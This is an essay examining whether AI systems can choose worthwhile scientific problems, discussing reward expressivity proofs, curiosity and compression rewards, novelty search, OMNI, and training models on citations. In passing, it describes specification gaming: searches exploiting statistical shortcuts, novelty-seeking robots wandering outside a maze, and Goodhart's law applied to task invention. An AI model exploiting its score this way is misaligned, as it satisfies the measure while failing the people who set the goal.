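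Accuracy does not tell a system what to predict. Suppose its score is the sum of *w* × *a* over all possible experiments, where *a* is how accurately it predicts an experiment and *w* is how much that experiment matters. The essay's proposal defines *a* but not *w*. If every experiment counts equally, the easiest way to get a high score is to drop the same ball a million times and predict the result each time. Checking predictions for errors also wouldn't reveal a neglected subject, since a chemist who never measured air made no false predictions about it.

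A defender of objective functions could answer that scoring a system on a wide enough range of experiments would partly solve this problem. A general theory improves many predictions at once, so the system would score better by finding general theories, without anyone telling it which ones matter. This seems partly right, and it may explain some of what scientists mean by importance. But somebody still has to choose the range of experiments, and most true generalisations about dropped balls are not important enough to spend a career on.

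The OECD essay concedes much of this. It says that even the most automated systems usually start from a hypothesis that people give them, and that there are no universally accepted criteria for a discovery's originality or relevance. It also lists Kitano's requirement that a system choose its topics strategically as a challenge still to overcome.

Anyone who fixes an objective before searching assumes that the relevant variables are already known, as Farr did with his cholera records. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised* argues that this assumption is rarely justified in poorly understood subjects, and that automated laboratories tend to filter out as noise the odd results that might show it is wrong. This is a good reason to keep anomalies but a weaker reason to think machines cannot notice them, because the essay says that automated systems do not register surprise "unless surprise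 has been explicitly encoded as a metric". Researchers have written several such metrics, including formulas for curiosity and novelty.

A system that optimises a scoring function can still leave the choice of problem to the person who writes that function. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example from Google called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). The user gives ERA a scientific problem and a measure of success, according to *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026), which marked the system's publication in *Nature* that May. ERA then works much like the bin-packing system, with a language model rewriting the programs that score well, but it also returns to programs it has neglected.

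ERA does this well. It produced 40 methods that beat every published method on a public leaderboard for combining single-cell data from different experiments. In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates from expert teams.

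Designing the scores takes a surprising amount of judgement. For a set of integrals that standard software gets wrong, the team scored each answer as −log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the error as a fraction of the true value. A person had to foresee that a single terrible answer could dominate the search, and choose the logarithm to prevent it. With natural logarithms, an answer with *e* = 100 loses about 4.6 points instead of 100.

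In another project, the team used ERA to model the neural activity of a simulated zebrafish larva. An unconstrained search found models that predicted well by using statistical shortcuts. When the researchers supplied wiring diagrams, the search recovered the mechanism that drove the circuit. The score for prediction alone did not lead to the discovery the researchers wanted, which counts against the view that prediction is enough.

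Aygün and colleagues say that inventing a score for an open-ended scientific problem takes expertise and creativity. When a search with ERA does not reach its goal, "the user iterates the scoring function". This is good evidence that problem formulation remained a human job in one of the strongest systems of its kind. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI system could do that job, because Google designed ERA to take its score from a user.

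Engineers could add a second system that revises the score, but it would need a standard for telling a better score from a worse one, and the same question would arise about that standard. People have the same difficulty, which is a problem for sceptics who say that the chain has to end with a person. Lavoisier revised his own standard, presumably without consulting a higher formula that he could have written out.

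### Whether such a function exists at all

In a trivial sense, an objective function for choosing problems must exist. We could score a machine +1 whenever it does what a scientist with excellent judgement would do in the same situation, and −1 whenever it does not. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives this construction for any fixed rule that says what to do in each situation. But the function is useless to anyone who doesn't already know what the scientist would do. The claim that no objective function exists is therefore interesting only if it means that no function can express the scientist's goal, as opposed to copying her behaviour.

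Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a general version of this question. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. If this is always true, it applies to the goal of doing interesting research.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a setting in which Alice has a task in mind for Bob and can convey it only through rewards.

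Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. In a simplified version, a robot works on Monday and Tuesday and can spend each day in the laboratory or the library. Alice wants it to spend one day in each, in either order. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for the laboratory and the library on Monday, and *c* and *d* the corresponding rewards on Tuesday.

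| Plan | Total reward | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, then library | *a* + *d* | Yes |
| Library, then laboratory | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Laboratory both days | *a* + *c* | No |
| Library both days | *b* + *d* | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable plans add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger. So no choice of the four rewards reproduces Alice's preferences.

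When Abel and colleagues drew random tasks in small artificial environments, some of the tasks were impossible to express in nearly every setting they tried. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, and any direction will do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why this task cannot be expressed: if always going north and always going east are both optimal, then any mixture of the two is also optimal, including a zigzag. A researcher who should specialise in one field, whichever it is, has much the same task.

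The theorem rules out a reward for commitment, as the sceptics need, only if the reward has no access to the past. Suppose the robot's state on Tuesday includes where it spent Monday. Alice can then give a reward of 1 on Tuesday for going to the other place and 0 for anything else, so both acceptable plans earn 1 and the other two earn 0. Similarly, if the agent on the grid remembers its last direction, she can reward it for repeating that direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports that Abel and several co-authors later resolved the two-state example by enlarging the state in a similar way. Scientists remember what they have worked on, and an AI agent can keep a record, so the theorem is a poor argument that no objective function can capture interest.

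Bowling and colleagues also give a positive result. Take someone's preferences among whole histories, meaning complete sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over them. A reward that may depend on the past always exists if these preferences meet four conditions:

- completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them
- transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C
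- independence: mixing both options with the same chance of a third does not change which she prefers
- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B

A classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then gives every history a number, its utility. The reward for each step is the resulting change in utility. If a research career has a utility of 3 after one year, 3 after two and 10 after three, the yearly rewards are 3, 0 and 7, which add up to 10. Markov rewards need a fifth condition on how much an earlier event may change the importance of later ones, and the task with the two days violates it.

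The proof still holds if a scientist's preferences change as she learns, because it ranks complete histories. The function can therefore reward weighing the air only in histories where the other weights have failed to add up. But nobody in 1770 could have drawn up that ranking, and the theorem shows that a function exists but not how to find it. Even a hundred successive choices between two options make 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, about 10³⁰. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent of limited power might not be able to compute such a reward.

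A sceptic who insists that no function exists must therefore reject at least one of the conditions, and completeness is the most promising one to reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable outcomes or values without a common measure. Research may well involve both. A mathematician might be unable to rank a year on prime numbers against a year on knots. If she were merely indifferent, adding a slightly better office to one option would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, the two years are incomparable for her, and assigning each a single number cannot represent her preferences.

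Incomparability is less of a problem for an AI system than for a theory of value. Any finite list of projects can be numbered so that the numbers agree with every ranking the mathematician makes and order the remaining pairs arbitrarily. A machine that chose the project with the highest number would never choose one when she thought another on the list was better. The numbers would not represent her hesitation between projects she can't rank, which may matter to philosophers, but she also has to choose a project despite that hesitation.

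The remaining claim is that the function exists but no machine can learn it. This is plausible partly because records show which questions scientists pursued, but rarely what the abandoned ones would have led to. The number of possible histories also makes it plausible, but a huge number of unseen cases does not by itself prevent learning, since a language model has never seen most of the sentences it can continue. Models trained on experts' judgements of research test the claim more directly.

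### The evolution reply

Human beings became interested in things without a function for interest, though the argument so far has assumed that a machine would need one. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, and curiosity is not part of that criterion. Animals that explored their surroundings sometimes found food or avoided danger, and left more offspring than those that did not, so the inclination to explore spread. Once people had it, they could direct it at things with no bearing on reproduction, such as number theory.

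This counts against the third premise, that AI systems can do only what optimising an objective function gives them, if the premise means that a system can pursue nothing beyond its training objective. Natural selection shaped people by one criterion, but they pursue other things too. According to *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), if the reward hypothesis holds for humans, then evolution shaped the reward signals in our bodies over millions of years, and it is not obvious what those signals are based on. The reply also greatly weakens the claim that nobody can write down a formula for interest, since people have interests without anyone having written one for them.

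In 2021, David Silver and colleagues made a similar suggestion about machines. Their "reward is enough" hypothesis is that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. This is a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, which is only that rewards can express any goal. Abel and colleagues left open whether reward can produce the right attributes of thought as well as the right behaviour.

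Natural selection is not really an objective function. Nobody computes an organism's fitness in advance, and what counts as fit changes with the climate and with other organisms. But this is a weak answer to the evolution reply, because engineers can also train systems in changing surroundings and against one another.

A better answer is that selection for reproduction also produced bacteria and oak trees, which have no curiosity. The criterion was the same in every case, so it cannot by itself explain human curiosity. The circumstances must also have mattered a great deal. Our ancestors were long-lived animals that had to find things out for themselves and could learn from one another. Developers train most AI systems in very different circumstances. A system rewarded for answering questions that people set gains nothing by pursuing a question of its own, and will often lose reward by doing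 so. A sceptic can therefore accept everything in the evolution story and still expect present methods to produce systems that work diligently but have no interests of their own.

This seems to me the sceptics' strongest argument, but it is about how developers currently train their systems, and they can change that. Unlike natural selection, they can also choose what to keep. Shepherds could not have written a formula for a good sheepdog, but they bred good sheepdogs by keeping the puppies that worked well. This is harder to do with research, because a shepherd can judge a dog within a year or two, while it may take decades to learn whether a question was a good one.

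## Curiosity and novelty as quantities a machine can maximise

Engineers who want a machine to pick good questions cannot wait decades to learn which ones were good. Since 1990, some have instead rewarded systems for things they can measure immediately, such as how much a system has just learned or how new its latest result is. A reward computed from a system's own learning or surprise is called an intrinsic reward, and it is the engineering counterpart of interest.

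"Interest" can mean a feeling, a motive or a guide to search. Jocelyn Bell Burnell presumably felt curious about the scruff on her charts, which turned out to be a pulsar. Her interest also kept her recording it and singled it out from the other marks. The sceptics' argument is about which questions a discoverer pursues, so testing it requires formal counterparts of the motive and the guide, but not of the feeling. A machine that felt nothing and still kept recording the scruff would also have had the pulsar on its charts, which is one reply to a sceptic who insists that neither the motive nor the guide works without the feeling.

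### Rewards for surprise and for learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built some of the earliest curious programs. His 1990 system, described in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), had a predictor, which forecast what the system would sense next, and a controller, which chose its actions. The controller's reward was proportional to the predictor's error. This sent the system to places where its predictions were poor, on the optimistic assumption that it would learn something there.

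Rewarding a system for its prediction errors can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a system can watch either of two coins, a fair one and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Its error on each toss, measured in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the side that came up. This is the usual penalty for language models. With the fair coin, its best prediction is ½ for each side, which gives an error of 1 bit on every toss. With the biased coin, its average error falls to about 0.47 bits once it has learned the bias. A system rewarded for its errors will therefore watch the fair coin for ever, although it has nothing to learn from it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because a screen full of static would trap the system in the same way.

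In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement instead of its error. He later restated the idea in terms of data compression, which means writing the same information in fewer bits. Compression progress is the number of bits needed to encode past observations before learning, minus the number needed after.

Take 100 tosses of each coin. Before the system has learned anything, it writes one bit per toss, so either record costs 100 bits. No code does better on average for the fair coin, so the record still costs 100 bits afterwards and progress is 0. For the biased coin, the system can give short codes to long runs of heads. The average cost per toss is then

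−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The record shrinks to about 47 bits, so progress is about 53 bits. Once the system has learned the bias, it learns nothing from more tosses and the reward stops.

The calculation also has to include the bits needed to describe what the system has learned, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) explain in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. Writing down how many of the 100 tosses were heads takes up to 7 bits, so the saving is nearer 46 bits than 53. Without this correction, a system that memorised all 100 tosses of the fair coin would appear to have compressed them to zero bits.

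Schmidhuber defines interestingness as the rate at which data become more compressible to a particular observer, and a discovery as an unusually large step in compression. Newton's law of gravity fits this definition well because a few symbols greatly shorten the description of countless falling objects. The definition also explains why a dark room and a screen of static are both boring. The observer can already compress the view of the dark room as far as possible, and cannot learn to compress the static. The observer matters because some regularities are hard to find. The decimal digits of π look random to a program that only counts how often each digit occurs, even though a short program can generate all of them.

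This is a formula for something very like curiosity, which is a problem for the view that nobody can write one down. But it is a poor measure of importance, because a trivial pattern in a large file could easily score higher than the discovery of oxygen. If the system had stored a million tosses of the biased coin before it noticed the bias, noticing it would save about 531,000 bits, which is 10,000 times the saving from 100 tosses for the same small fact.

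The reward also comes too late to guide the choice of what to study, because the system has to study something before it can tell how much there was to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a useful measure of interest must forecast progress. They say this would be hard for a machine to learn because what counts as interesting changes as the system improves, measuring how much one example teaches may take a whole training run, and it is difficult to tell which of many examples led to an improvement.

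They then ask whether past progress predicts future progress. In their model, a computer searches for ever shorter programs that reproduce a given string of data, and each one it finds counts as progress. They prove that expected future progress shrinks exponentially with the time since the computer last found a shorter program. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer agreed with the prediction.

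The theorem is about spending more computing time on the same data, so it does not justify advising a researcher to leave a problem that has stopped yielding results, although that is often good advice. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem using mathematics that other people had developed since Fermat's time, much of it for other purposes. A forecast based only on the history of attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem would not have accounted for that mathematics.

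### AM, Eurisko and rules written by hand

Douglas Lenat wrote his rules for interest directly into the Automated Mathematician (AM), a program that reportedly rediscovered prime numbers. Lenat and Brown report in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some of AM's rules guided it towards promising topics and experiments, and others judged its results for usefulness and "interestingness". AM added concepts that did well to its vocabulary and could then build on them. Another rule raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned, so some of AM's apparent interests may have been Lenat's own.

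Lenat and Brown thought that AM eventually ran into trouble because it could not find powerful new rules for the new fields it uncovered. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to overcome this by exploring and improving the rules themselves. Its best-known success was designing a fleet for a war game, though Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

Other researchers doubted how much either program had shown. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that Lenat's techniques remained obscure despite the program's impressive performance. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepted that AM had behaved in interesting and novel ways, but considered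 it a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would have explained its successes and failures.

Dietterich's complaint is the most damaging, because without such studies nobody can say how much of AM's success came from its rules and how much from Lenat. AM does suggest that fixed rules for judging what is interesting can work for a while in one field and then stop working as the subject changes. A sceptic would have predicted this, though it has little bearing on rules that a machine learns from data.

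### A curious robot in a chemistry laboratory

Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020), in *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*, used a curiosity algorithm to choose real experiments. Their robot mixed several ingredients into oil droplets that move through water by themselves, which chemists study as very simple models of living cells. The algorithm explored what the droplets could do, rather than optimising for a target such as the fastest droplet. On the same experimental budget, it found about ten times as much variety in their behaviour as choosing recipes at random would have.

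The algorithm was designed to find variety, so this mainly shows that it worked. The robot's exploration also led to a more interesting, unplanned result. The team noticed that the droplets responded suddenly, and in a very specific way, to slight changes in temperature. They then identified six kinds of movement and charted the times and temperatures at which each occurs.

Lee Cronin, a member of the team, argues that AI cannot do science because it does not set its own problems. His work on the robot is consistent with this, since he and his colleagues describe it as an assistant, and people chose to study droplets and followed up the finding. But nobody had asked the robot how the droplets respond to temperature. Its choice of experiments revealed an oddity worth asking about, much as the radio telescope's charts did for Bell Burnell.

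### Why ambitious objectives can mislead

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two AI researchers, think that having an objective often prevents discovery. They argue that the way to a distant goal usually goes through intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones, and that many of these look nothing like the goal. A search that scores everything by how close it is to the goal will discard them. Their 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives* gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them further in before you can get them out. The paper calls a problem deceptive when its score leads the search away from the solution.

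In an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, *The Trap of the Objective*, Stanley gives the example of vacuum tubes. The people who developed the tubes were not trying to build a computer, but the first computers used them. He thinks that if brilliant scientists in 1850 had been told to forget about tubes and build a computer, they would have produced neither.

His other example comes from Picbreeder, a website he helped create, where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Stanley was breeding variations on a picture of an alien's face when its eyes drifted down and began to look like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car. If he had wanted a car from the start, he says, he would never have picked a face. Researchers later set some of Picbreeder's pictures as explicit targets for the same breeding algorithm, and it could not find them again.

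Stories of this kind are persuasive partly because we know how they ended. Many curious devices and pictures must have led nowhere, and nobody has counted them. Some people also reach ambitious goals by aiming at them, as Shinya Yamanaka did with stem cells. But he had a limited list of genes to try, so he knew roughly where to look. The argument is stronger for goals that nobody knows how to reach. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its score is about which direction to take.

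Lehman and Stanley tested the argument with an algorithm called novelty search. It evolves small neural networks that control a robot, keeping and varying the ones with the highest scores. The score measures how different a network's behaviour is from earlier behaviour:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances to the *k* most similar behaviours among the current networks and an archive of past ones. If *k* is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. A behaviour the search has already produced many times scores close to 0.

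In the maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as its final position. They compared novelty search with a version of the algorithm that scored robots by how close they came to the exit, and with one that selected networks at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it. In the walking experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to get as far as it could.

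| Experiment | Novelty search | Search for the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search also needed only about a third as many trials as the search for the goal. The walking results show how novelty search can work. Scoring robots on distance rewards those that fall far forward, which is a bad start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, but these soon run out, and then a robot can do something new only by staying on its feet. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, while the best from the search for distance covered 6.8.

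Novelty search depends heavily on its surroundings. In the open maze, the robot could leave and earn high scores by stopping at new places in the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search also depends on which differences in behaviour the researchers choose to count. When Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour only by its distance from the exit, two robots on opposite sides of the exit could look the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

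A research field has no set boundaries, and nobody gives scientists a list of the differences that matter. For example, a novelty search of eighteenth-century chemistry that compared only the weights of solids and liquids would have treated many different experiments with air as the same.

### Novelty is also a score

Novelty search has an objective function too. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". They use "objective" to mean a target, such as the exit of a maze, but the novelty score is an objective function in the sense that matters for the sceptics' argument. The score for a given behaviour changes as the archive grows, but it is still a reward, just one that depends on the past.

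The experiments show that a search can reach a goal more reliably when it scores candidates by how much they differ from earlier ones than when it scores them by how close they are to the goal. Both scores are objective functions, so anyone who cites Stanley and Lehman in support of the second premise, that no objective function can capture the choice of what to pursue, needs a further argument.

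Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty is not the same as interest. A robot can keep finding new places to stop in a maze long after it has found the exit. Reaching each place requires a slightly different skill, and some may require a complicated one, but they admit that a person watching would be unimpressed. In the interview, Stanley says that people draw on their whole life experience when they find something interesting. He thinks this judgement uses more information than pursuing a distant objective does, because we know our own past well but know very little about the circumstances in which we might reach the objective.

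This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will capture interest in a short formula. If interest is a summary of decades of experience, a few terms will leave most of it out. But the same argument gives some hope that a machine could learn it, because a large neural network also summarises a great deal of experience, though mostly that of other people rather than its own.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

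Stanley and Lehman's larger aim is open-ended search, which keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed final target. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed a definition of open-endedness that doesn't use the word "interesting". A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, however much of it the observer has seen so far, later items are harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of it makes any later item easier to predict.

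Neither coin meets this definition. Watching the fair coin for longer does not help anyone predict it, and later tosses of the biased coin are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A well-planned course of lectures meets it while the course lasts. The tenth lecture would baffle someone who had heard only two, but is much easier for someone who has heard nine. However, an endless course on the increasingly elaborate rules of an invented card game would also meet the definition, even if nobody cared about the game.

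In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, tried to combine learning progress with a judgement of what is interesting. Learning progress here means how much a system's success rate at a task has recently changed. Practising the tasks with the most learning progress avoids those that are too easy or too hard, but a system can still get stuck on endless trivial variations, such as laying out the same cutlery in slightly different ways. The researchers argue that hand-written formulas for novelty or interest always seem to go wrong when a system maximises them. They therefore use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that it has been trained on a huge amount of writing about what people found interesting or boring.

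The system gives each task a weight according to its learning progress. It then prompts the language model with a list of the tasks the system already does well, to find out which of the others are interesting. It multiplies the weight of any task labelled "boring" by 0.001, so the system hardly ever practises that task. In an experiment with an unlimited number of possible tasks, the language model also invented new tasks and wrote the code to check whether the system had succeeded at them.

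The main test used Crafter, a simple game in which players gather materials and make tools. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the system could never complete. They ran similar tests in BabyAI, a world of small rooms and coloured objects, and in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

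| World | OMNI | Learning progress alone | Random choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| BabyAI | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| AI2-THOR | 13 | 2 | 0 |

In Crafter, the system learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with OMNI, 9 with learning progress alone and 3 when tasks were chosen at random. In both Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI did almost as well as a version that used the researchers' own labels of which tasks were interesting instead of the language model's judgements.

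This is evidence that a machine can have a usable guide to what is interesting without anyone writing it down as a formula. The language model learned by predicting text, and another system used its judgements, converted into numbers, to choose what to do. But the judgements were easy. Recognising that air belongs in chemistry is much harder than recognising that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting six. The kitchen result is also partly due to a weak comparison, because the system without OMNI had to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too difficult.

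Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply to their own method if developers train a system to invent tasks that the language model rates as interesting. They suggest regularly correcting the model with people's judgements, which would keep people involved in choosing what counts as interesting.

A language model can estimate what a person would want to learn next, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber worry that a machine with different knowledge and abilities might learn more from something else. They also doubt that a language model could tell promising directions from dead ends in subjects that people have not explored. The first concern matters less if the aim is discoveries that human scientists value, but the second matters a great deal because breakthroughs often come from areas where there is little human opinion to imitate.

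### Later measures of interest

A follow-up system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), writes its practice worlds as computer code, so it is not limited to one game. Its design imitates how researchers use the literature. The system generates a new task based on a few related ones in its archive. A language model then compares the new task with the most similar existing ones and judges whether it is interesting. Only tasks that pass this check can serve as starting points for others. The check helps because language models are often better at judging ideas than at coming up with them.

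*AutoDiscovery* (2025) applies an intrinsic reward to scientific data. Given a collection of datasets, it proposes hypotheses and tests them by running code. Its reward is Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the evidence changes a belief. If the system gave a hypothesis a probability of 50% before the test and 90% after it, the surprise is

0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

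In 1995, Schmidhuber used a reward based on how much an observation changes a machine's beliefs. A change in confidence from 90% to 91% gives less than 0.001 bits. This kind of reward avoids the noisy TV problem, because static is hard to predict but does not change the machine's beliefs.

Human judges in one study were also surprised by about two-thirds of the findings that *AutoDiscovery* scored as surprising. That is encouraging for a system that chooses its own hypotheses, although people had chosen the datasets. But a surprising finding is not necessarily important. An error in the data can be very surprising, and a finding may score as surprising only because the language model lacked information about the subject.

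*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a formula can match human interest. It studied Mathlib, a large library of theorems whose proofs a computer has checked. It took three signs that mathematicians had singled out a theorem: it was marked as a main result in its file, it was on a list of notable theorems, or people had given it a name. It then fitted a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the length of a theorem's proof and the number of earlier results it rests on, to predict which theorems people had singled out.

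When people had singled out only one of two theorems from the same area of mathematics, the weighted sum ranked that one higher in 78 to 83% of cases. Guessing would give 50%. The best-known simple formula, proof length divided by statement length, did so in 67 to 69% of cases. Information about how often later proofs had used a theorem did not improve the predictions. A theorem scored well if its proof was long relative to its statement and drew on a deep chain of results from several areas.

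Mathematicians also agreed more than one might expect. A single set of weights had 91 to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted to each of the three signs separately. The same weights sufficed for algebraists and probability theorists, although individual authors had small, stable preferences.

Theorems scored higher if they were new compared with earlier results, but lower if a general language model assigned their wording a low probability. Surprise in this sense was a poor guide, and it differs from Bayesian surprise because an improbable sentence need not change anyone's beliefs. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the different formulas for surprise as one measure of interest.

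Gangloff's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that no formula can capture interest. His formula, which is only a weighted sum, captures a good part of what mathematicians single out. But its most informative features describe the proof, so it mostly helps with recognising why an answer matters once somebody has it, and much less with choosing a question. When he used only the statements of theorems from ordinary research papers, the formula was right in only 53% of comparisons.

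The formula also did poorly at two tasks that matter for open-ended research. The first was to pick out theorems that people had singled out from dull variants written by a language model, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the formula ranked the original first in 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing, and that small advantage did not carry over to new types of variant. The second task was to compare definitions, and the formula was right in about 61% of comparisons. Gangloff found that later use was a better guide to which definitions people valued, and that nothing he measured in a definition's form predicted how much people would use it.

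The weakness with definitions is the more serious of the two for a claim about breakthroughs. The concept of the electromagnetic field, for example, changed physics because of what people could do with it afterwards. Gangloff suggests that a machine could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use, which is roughly what mathematicians do. But in the meantime it would have to decide which of them to spend time on.

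## Can a machine learn to judge which research is worth pursuing?

Philosophers of science call an idea pursuitworthy to the extent that it deserves work, whether or not it is likely to be true. A hypothesis with a 5% chance of being right can deserve more work than one with a 90% chance, if testing it takes few resources and the answer would matter. Research taste is skill in judging which problems, ideas and experiments are worth the effort. The OMNI experiments needed only a crude version of this skill, to tell interesting tasks from dull ones in simple games. Other groups have tried to teach models to judge real research, or to measure how well they already do it.

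### What scientists do, what they praise and what deserves work

A model could learn to predict what scientists will work on, predict what they will praise, or judge what deserves work, and these tasks are easy to confuse. In 2023 Mario Krenn and colleagues ran a competition, which Donal Khosrowi describes in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*. Ten systems used a map of the concepts in AI research to predict which unconnected pairs later papers would bring together. This tested how well they could predict what scientists will work on. A later system by Xuemei Gu and Krenn predicted which new pairs would attract many citations, which is closer to predicting praise.

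The research that scientists pursue and admire can be very different from the research that deserves their attention. William Farr, for example, defended the theory that foul air caused cholera. A good forecaster of nineteenth-century medicine would have expected physicians to keep studying foul air and to admire careful studies of it, even though they should have been studying contaminated water.

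Nobody keeps a record of which research was worth pursuing, so most studies of whether machines can learn research taste rely instead on publications, which show what scientists did, or on citations and ratings, which show what they praised.

### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two ideas is better than to give one idea a mark out of ten. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. Each idea has a score *s*, and the chance that a judge prefers idea A to idea B depends only on the difference:

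P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ))

If two items have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will prefer each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, they will prefer the higher-scoring item about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. So if judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Scores from very few comparisons are unreliable. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), which covers taste in general, fits the model only when items have been compared with at least three others on average.

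A network can also learn to compute the score from an idea's text. Training then lowers the penalty −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the choice people made. The penalty is about 0.31 if the network scored the preferred idea 1 point above the other, and about 1.31 if it scored that idea 1 point below. This penalty is an objective function, and a network trained to lower it can score ideas that no judge has seen. Some of the systems below don't compute scores and instead learn to predict the winner of each pair directly.

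The difficulty is in deciding who won. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect to receive over all future years. In practice they have to stop counting after some number of years, *n*:

impact = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

where *c*₁ is the expected number of citations in the first year, and so on. Imagine two papers from the same field and year. The popular one gets 20 citations a year for five years and 2 a year after that. Everyone ignores the other for 30 years, and then it gets 50 a year.

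| Years counted | Popular paper | Ignored paper |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 150 | 0 |
| 40 | 170 | 500 |

The ignored paper does not overtake the popular one until year 34, so every earlier comparison between them trains a model to rank the popular one higher. If the ignored paper loses all its comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model has no best-fitting score for it, because every lower score fits the data slightly better. A training set that included much older papers would contain some correctly labelled late successes, but a model could learn from them only if late successes shared something that shows in their text.

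### Training on ratings, citations and journals

Gu and Krenn's system SciMuse uses a language model to suggest research ideas. According to *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,400 of its suggestions for interest on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5, including 394 (about 9% of the total) that scored 5. Gu and Krenn then used the ratings to train two systems to predict how interesting experts would find a new idea, and they report that the predictions are accurate. But a group leader can rate a suggestion very interesting without committing anyone to pursue it, which might take a doctoral student three years.

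Tong and colleagues had far more data, because citation counts are freely available. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They then used reinforcement learning to train language models to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and choose the more cited paper. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

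Small models that had barely coped with the task improved the most. A more capable model, with about 30 billion weights, improved from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs of papers, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. An answer counted only if the model chose the correct paper in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. The 30-billion-weight model scored 83.1% on pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period.

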